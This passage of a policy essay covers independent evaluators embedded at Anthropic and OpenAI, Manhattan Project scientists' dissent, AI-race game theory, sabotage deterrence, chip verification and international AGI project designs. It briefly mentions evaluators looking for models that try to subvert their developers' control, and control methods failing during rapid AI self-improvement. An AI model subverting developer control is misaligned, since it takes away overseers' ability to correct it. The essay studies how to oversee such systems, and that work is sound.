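Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work and that the company was also using SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them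 as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Those terms were a clear improvement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had written *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) from a single internal document, under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

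Anthropic was stricter about METR's study of how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information, which seems broader than the categories announced three weeks earlier. Anthropic used this right to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

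METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts would be most useful for interpreting such ambiguous evidence, but they cannot see it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements while the methods for measuring loss of control remain so unsettled. That seems right for standards, but for a single urgent decision, a trusted evaluator's verdict is still much better than the developer's alone.

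OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four assessors:

- Apollo Research, a safety lab, has a team of six for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control.
- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
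- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders know least about, but it can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says the arrangement does not give it employee-like access.

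Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

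Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let credible assessors in, but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge. They also fall short of GovAI's September paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which recommends continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Assessors can check a set of tests during a six-week visit, but they cannot tell whether the company behaves differently after they leave.

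### Which terms could survive classification

| Term | Where it applies now | In a classified project |
|---|---|---|
| Office space and internal tools | Anthropic | Survives for assessors who hold clearances |
| The host approves the assessors | OpenAI | Gets stronger, because officials grant and withdraw clearances |
| No veto over publication | Anthropic | Fails, unless the founding law requires an unclassified version |
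| Right to discuss redactions | Both companies | Survives in part, because officials could classify the discussion too |
| Full report to an oversight committee | OpenAI | Survives if the committee's members hold clearances |

Classification is much stronger than a company's right to redact, because an assessor who published classified evidence could go to prison, while one who broke an agreement with Anthropic would risk a lawsuit. The government would also have a stronger reason than Anthropic to withhold evidence, since its concern would be China rather than rival companies. Officials would most likely let the public see a verdict and little else, as happened with METR's study.

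The rules for inspectors general suggest a partial remedy. As Hastings-Woodhouse explains, the defence secretary must send Congress the findings of the department's inspector general twice a year. The findings must become public within 60 days, apart from anything that might threaten national security. A founding law could put the assessors' reports on the same timetable. Without a deadline, officials could keep a report from the public just by reviewing it slowly.

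The full report to an oversight committee is the easiest term to carry over, and secrecy makes it more important. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. Assessors at a private company can publicly embarrass managers who ignore them, but they would lose that threat in a classified project. The law would have to give their findings weight another way, for instance by forbidding the board to vote on a new model until it had their report.

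### The Manhattan Project scientists

If these protections fail, a researcher has to decide whether to stay, object or leave. Scientists on the Manhattan Project did all three between late 1944 and the summer of 1945.

Rotblat had joined because he feared a German bomb, and he left after learning late in 1944 that Germany had given up trying to build one. Security officers suspected him of spying for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going, so his departure neither slowed the work nor started an argument at Los Alamos. His influence came later, when he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash.

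Four physicists who stayed, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised top officials through the Interim Committee, which considered how to use the bomb and what to do about atomic energy afterwards. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that officials set up their panel partly to appease scientists who worried about using the bomb first and about an arms race with the Soviet Union. In June 1945 the four reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. They also advised telling the Soviet Union and other allies about the bomb before it was used. In July Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin, but only in vague terms.

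A committee of seven in Chicago, led by Franck, disagreed with them. The Franck Report of 11 June 1945 recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. It predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and ruin the chance of international control. Franck took the report to Washington himself, relying on the promise from 1942, which gave him a right to speak but did not oblige anyone to answer him. He did not get to see the war secretary, Henry Stimson.

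Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then organised a petition to President Truman. Seventy scientists signed the final version, dated 17 July, which asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms. Szilard sent it through official channels, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until 1 August, and Truman apparently never saw it. Formal dissent channels are meant to prevent this, and the head of a project should not control delivery as Groves did.

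None of these efforts changed how the United States used the bomb. But after the war, when they could finally talk about the bomb in public, many of the Chicago scientists campaigned against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic research, and in 1946 Congress put a civilian commission in charge instead. The scientists were persuasive partly because they had helped build the bomb.

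### Staff protest at AI companies

Staff at AI companies have had more power over their employers than the physicists did, because they can speak to the press and move to a competitor. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. But the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

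In 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic in court against the Pentagon, although their own employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. They put their informed views on the public record, which the Chicago scientists could not do until the war was over. But like Szilard's petition, this did not change the government's position.

A merged project would remove most of the conditions that made these protests possible. Staff would have no rival American lab to join and could not discuss classified work with a newspaper. The law also forbids federal employees to strike, so researchers' ability to strike would depend on whether the project employed them directly or through contractors. But replacements would need security clearances as well as rare skills, so although the project might easily absorb one resignation, 30 at once could delay it for months.

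### Staying or leaving

The argument for leaving is that a respected safety team makes a dangerous project look responsible. When Stimson defended the bombing of Japan in a 1947 magazine article, he quoted the four physicists' view that there was no acceptable alternative. An official could cite a merged project's safety researchers in the same way, and the researchers could not correct the record if their objections were secret.

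The argument for staying is that the project will probably go ahead anyway, and if safety researchers leave, it will lose the people best able to identify its problems. Franck and Szilard could object in detail because they still worked on the Manhattan Project. People who leave can still criticise, as former OpenAI safety researchers did in November when they called the terms for outside assessors unacceptable. But OpenAI and its assessors had published those terms. A classified project might publish nothing comparable, and a former employee's knowledge would soon go out of date.

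The case for staying depends largely on whether the safety team can stop anything. Researchers give up real influence by leaving if the project needs their consent before a training run, or if their dissent goes to the board and requires an answer. If they only write reports that managers may ignore, their presence mostly improves the project's reputation.

A job can drift from the first kind to the second without any one event that seems worth resigning over. Researchers can guard against this by writing down, before they join, what would make them leave, such as the team losing its computing power or the president overriding the board. Rotblat had such a condition, because he had come only to stop Germany from getting the bomb first. Many of his colleagues had come for the same reason, and most of them were still at work when Germany surrendered in May 1945.

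## Keeping the option to stop and to negotiate with rival states

The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb, but it continued after Germany surrendered. A merged AI project that set out to beat China could be just as hard to stop, because its contractors would expect more orders and nobody would know for certain how far ahead of China it was. One phone call can halt a training run for a night, but halting the whole project for a year would let China catch up unless China stopped too.

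Two of the seven features in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, the geopolitics unit and the verification project, would prepare for an agreement with rival states. Both are useful only if those states would want one.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the United States and China would both want an agreement not to race to superintelligence, based on two assumptions that the case for racing already needs. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments act rationally to protect their own survival and understand what superintelligence could do. The paper does not defend either assumption, but argues that anyone who believes both should expect a race to go very badly.

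The first danger they identify is war. To be decisive, an advantage must arrive too suddenly for rivals to keep up or step in, and it must defeat nuclear weapons so that rivals can't retaliate. A nuclear power that saw such a system coming might well attack the data centres before it was finished. The United States could avoid this only if China had not understood the danger, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it was about to win. But if China has not understood the danger, the United States has nobody to race. Secrecy is unlikely for a project that needs so much electricity and construction, and a race that China expects to win leaves no spare time for safety. Better protection against spies would not help much either, since it would stop China from erasing the US lead by stealing the project's work but give it more reason to attack.

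The other two dangers come after a victory. A sudden advantage requires AI to improve extremely fast, which is when methods of controlling it are most likely to fail. The few people in charge of a system that could defeat China's armed forces could also use it against their own country.

The first assumption may be too strong, because the advantage could be large without being decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligence. China would then have less reason to attack, but the United States could still want to be ahead. Katzke and Futerman answer that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. In principle it can, but it would build many of the same data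 centres, and officials in Beijing could not easily tell which goal the data centres served.

Governments may also understand less than the second assumption requires. Rendall and his co-authors expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it. Katzke and Futerman would say that a country has no need to race a rival that doesn't take superintelligence seriously. But the rival could start to do so later, and Washington might reasonably want a two-year head start. The danger of attack would then come near the end, when the project is hardest to give up.

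### How much trust a pause needs

Many people think of an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate this with points. Both sides get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table appears to swap the last two numbers, which contradicts their own explanation.)

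If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. On these numbers, a treaty could survive with very poor verification, as Katzke and Futerman conclude.

The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone and winning. If that value is 9, each side needs to be 50% sure that the other will hold back, and if it is 9.9, about 91% sure. Above 10, each side does better by racing even if it is certain the other will hold back, so the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A leader who expects to lose control of the system would accept the value of 2, but one whose engineers say that alignment is nearly solved would set it higher.

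*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. If both governments think losing control would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they are less worried, the outcome depends on how far ahead one state is. Two states that are nearly level tend to race. When one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other takes the risk of racing to catch up.

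This is awkward for a merged national project. If Chinese developers are only a few months behind, the two countries are close to the position in which pausing is hardest. A project that extended the American lead could make a pause more attractive to Washington but make Beijing feel that it had to gamble. In the model, both states are readier to pause if the loser has less to fear, so a credible promise to share the benefits would help. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, but a sceptic can put other numbers into the model.

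### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. AI projects are easy to sabotage, so a country that tried to dominate the world through AI should expect rivals to spy on it, then hack it and, if that failed, strike its data centres. Knowing this, countries would not try. The three say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. They also oppose a Manhattan Project for AI, because rivals would act to stop it.

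Deterrence of this kind works only if leaders believe in it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that there may always be somebody who has not heard. In their later paper with Rendall, they doubt that cyberattacks would stop a rival's programme, and find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over computing that looks harmless. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. If so, the threat would be weakest early on, when stopping is cheap, and strongest when both governments were most frightened. (Dung also helped to write the game-theory paper, so these three sources are less independent than they look.)

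Security causes a further problem. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, point out that a project's defences would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage it. Better security is one of the main arguments for merging the companies, but a merged project that achieved it would also prevent China from using covert monitoring and sabotage, leaving it with only diplomacy or bombing.

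Even critics of sabotage deterrence think it could give safety researchers some more time, and an open race also carries a risk of escalation. That time would be limited, because as chips and methods improve, a project needs fewer chips and becomes harder to find and disable.

### Watching rivals and planning for crises

The geopolitics unit that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would first have to find out how close rivals are. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their project less careful. She sees a more recent warning in the reaction to DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. Commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment" and American technology shares plunged, but later analysis suggested that the model's performance was predictable from existing trends.

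The unit would track the electricity use of Chinese data centres, chip smuggling, and the most important Chinese researchers and organisations. It would be separate from the people building AGI, because they would have a motive to exaggerate Chinese progress. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests putting it in the Defense Department, but that department might also favour estimates that suggest it needs better AI. Sending the unit's estimates to leaders of both parties in Congress would make exaggeration riskier.

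The unit would also write plans for five crises, in as much detail as the plan for nuclear war that the United States kept from 1961 to 2003:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The project finds a danger that it cannot fix soon, and stops. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the United States tell China, offer evidence that China can verify, and propose a non-proliferation treaty. The evidence must not teach China how to build the same model, so it would help if the two countries had already agreed on a test that each could run on its own systems.
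- **Theft of model weights.** Nobody can recall stolen weights, so the plan is mostly about diplomacy with whoever has them. If the project had paused the stolen model because it was dangerous, Washington would have to consider telling the thief.
- **A rival's breakthrough.** Strong evidence arrives that China has AGI or is about to get it. The project's leaders would be under great pressure to drop their pause thresholds that week, so the plan should say beforehand which safeguards stay.
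- **Threat of attack.** A nuclear-armed rival threatens to strike because it thinks that the project is about to succeed. The United States could offer inspections or a halt, but only if somebody had prepared them.
- **An internal power grab.** Hastings-Woodhouse mentions emergency shutdowns and military intervention. The Defense Department answers to the president, so a plan kept only there would be useless against a president who was part of the plot, and might even help. Congress should hold a copy.

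She says much more about the first of these than about the other four, which are still little more than headings.

### Checking that a rival has stopped

China would have little reason to match an American pause that it could not check. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Sandia National Laboratories could develop such checks, because it already works on remote sensing and verification. The team could include scientists from other countries if its clearance rules were lighter than the main project's. A good precedent is the joint experiment that American and Soviet scientists ran in 1988 to test seismic methods of verifying a treaty that limited the size of nuclear tests.

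Verifying an agreement would mean checking whether each country has undeclared data centres and whether its declared ones are running forbidden training. The first is easier to check because large data centres use a great deal of power and are visible to satellites, which is the main reason Katzke and Futerman are optimistic. They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, because it would need the very largest sites. They concede that this would change if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with far less computing.

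Hastings-Woodhouse is more worried about the second question. An inspector at a uranium plant can measure how enriched the material is, but nothing in a data centre physically distinguishes permitted computing from forbidden computing. She therefore looks to mechanisms built into the chips:

| Mechanism | What it does | Estimate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | A chip stops working without a valid licence | Possible in principle, but several years to develop and deploy |
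| Fixed set | A chip connects only to certain others, so nobody can build a large cluster | The same |
| Flexible mechanism | A programmable device refuses any computation that the agreed rules forbid | A convincing prototype after about 18 months of concerted work |

Even if that work had begun when she published in September 2025, the 18 months would not end until March 2027, and a prototype does nothing about chips already in use. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes relying partly on firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, which manufacturers can update without designing new hardware. In May 2026 Roussel and colleagues still said the lack of verification mechanisms could be a practical obstacle to a pause. In October Rendall and his co-authors treated it as an open question whether anyone could verify a worldwide moratorium and whether governments would accept the monitoring.

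Hastings-Woodhouse suggests speeding up development through a defence contract with Nvidia, which the government could make the company prioritise under the Defense Production Act. That may be the quickest way to get a working device, but Beijing is unlikely to trust one that an American company designed for the Pentagon. A joint design, modelled on the 1988 experiment, would take longer but be more useful.

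### Turning a national project towards a halt

Barnett and Scher want countries to build an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI development on demand. They expect countries to need it for a worldwide halt that lasts until researchers have good reason to think they can continue safely, which might take decades. They compare this halt with three other scenarios and rate four dangers in each.

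| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in of a bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies, light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, and the low ratings for a halt seem to assume that countries would obey it. They admit that a halt would be hard to achieve. They consider a national project unacceptably dangerous, but think that if one exists, it could still change course and work towards a halt. One question they want researchers to answer is how the project's leaders would recognise that their strategy had become too dangerous.

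A national project would have some advantages in carrying out a halt. It would already control most of the country's advanced chips, its engineers would know what a frontier training run looks like, and it might have the most convincing evidence of danger. But it would probably not have much time. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear tests in 1974 but did not run their joint experiment on checking the limit until 14 years later. A project that is six months ahead of China would need to begin work on verification before it decides to stop.

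The project could use its lead to force others to stop, but Beijing would see that as the bid for dominance that Katzke and Futerman expect it to resist. The alternative is to negotiate, which means asking China to freeze its work while behind. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that a mutual halt would last, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it. Their objection is strong for hacking, though less so for loss of control.

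MacAskill has suggested a smaller step, summarised in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). When AI crossed agreed capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and convene other nations to draft treaties. A president might accept this because the United States would keep even a narrow lead through a one-month pause. However, a month is too short to build any systems for verifying compliance with a treaty, and Forethought says it is unclear whether enforcement would work.

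### Sharing the project with other countries

MacAskill's plan for an international project would, from the beginning, give other governments some power to stop it. He models it on Intelsat, the international body that set up the first global satellite communications network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that chipmaking depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Those four could threaten to withhold equipment, which is one reason Washington might agree to share control.

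Under the draft treaty that Forethought published with the plan, members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations. Countries outside the project that respected the limit and attacked nobody would get a share of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. In terms of the game-theory model, these benefits reduce what a loser has to fear.

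Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept this. His milder version would let each founding country destroy only the chips it owns. Each founding country would also hold part of the encrypted model weights.

The draft treaty protects the other members less well than the plan does. For major decisions, such as when to release a model, the plan requires two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty requires only the votes, which are allocated by shares. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other founders 15% together, and countries in good standing 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale, but companies that bought them would not get votes. If companies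 bought them all, the United States would have 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, and could make every major decision alone. A final treaty would have to restore the requirement for the founders' consent.

The plan would reassure allies much more than it would reassure China, which could join as an ordinary member but not as a founder. Chinese officials can also read MacAskill's argument to American readers that the plan would let the US "entrench its dominance in AI".

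### Whether a project starts the race it hopes to end

Rendall and his co-authors do not think China is obviously racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They note that the United States has not raced consistently either, since it has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China. But they warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep saying that a race is under way. The United States would send that message very strongly by founding a national project to beat China.

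China's calm public conduct is only weak evidence that it isn't racing to develop frontier AI, because a government racing in secret would also appear calm. A large secret programme should still leave traces in power use and construction, which is a good reason to set up the intelligence unit before the project that its findings might justify.

In late September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese government's account, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still calls it AI. A paused project would need the incident channel to tell China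 that it had stopped. The published terms do not limit anyone's training or let either side inspect the other.

A national project that planned to halt later would alarm China most in the years before the halt, when Beijing would have only a promise to rely on. The United States could reduce that alarm by starting joint work on verification while the companies are still separate, and by telling China in advance what would make a merged project stop. Congress could also avoid defining the project's success as beating China, since a founding law that did so would give managers a reason to resist every pause and Beijing a reason to assume the worst.

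The two countries could also start by cooperating on safety research. Rendall and his co-authors think they might manage this even if every attempt to limit AI failed, and that whichever country built superintelligence first would then know more about how to align it.
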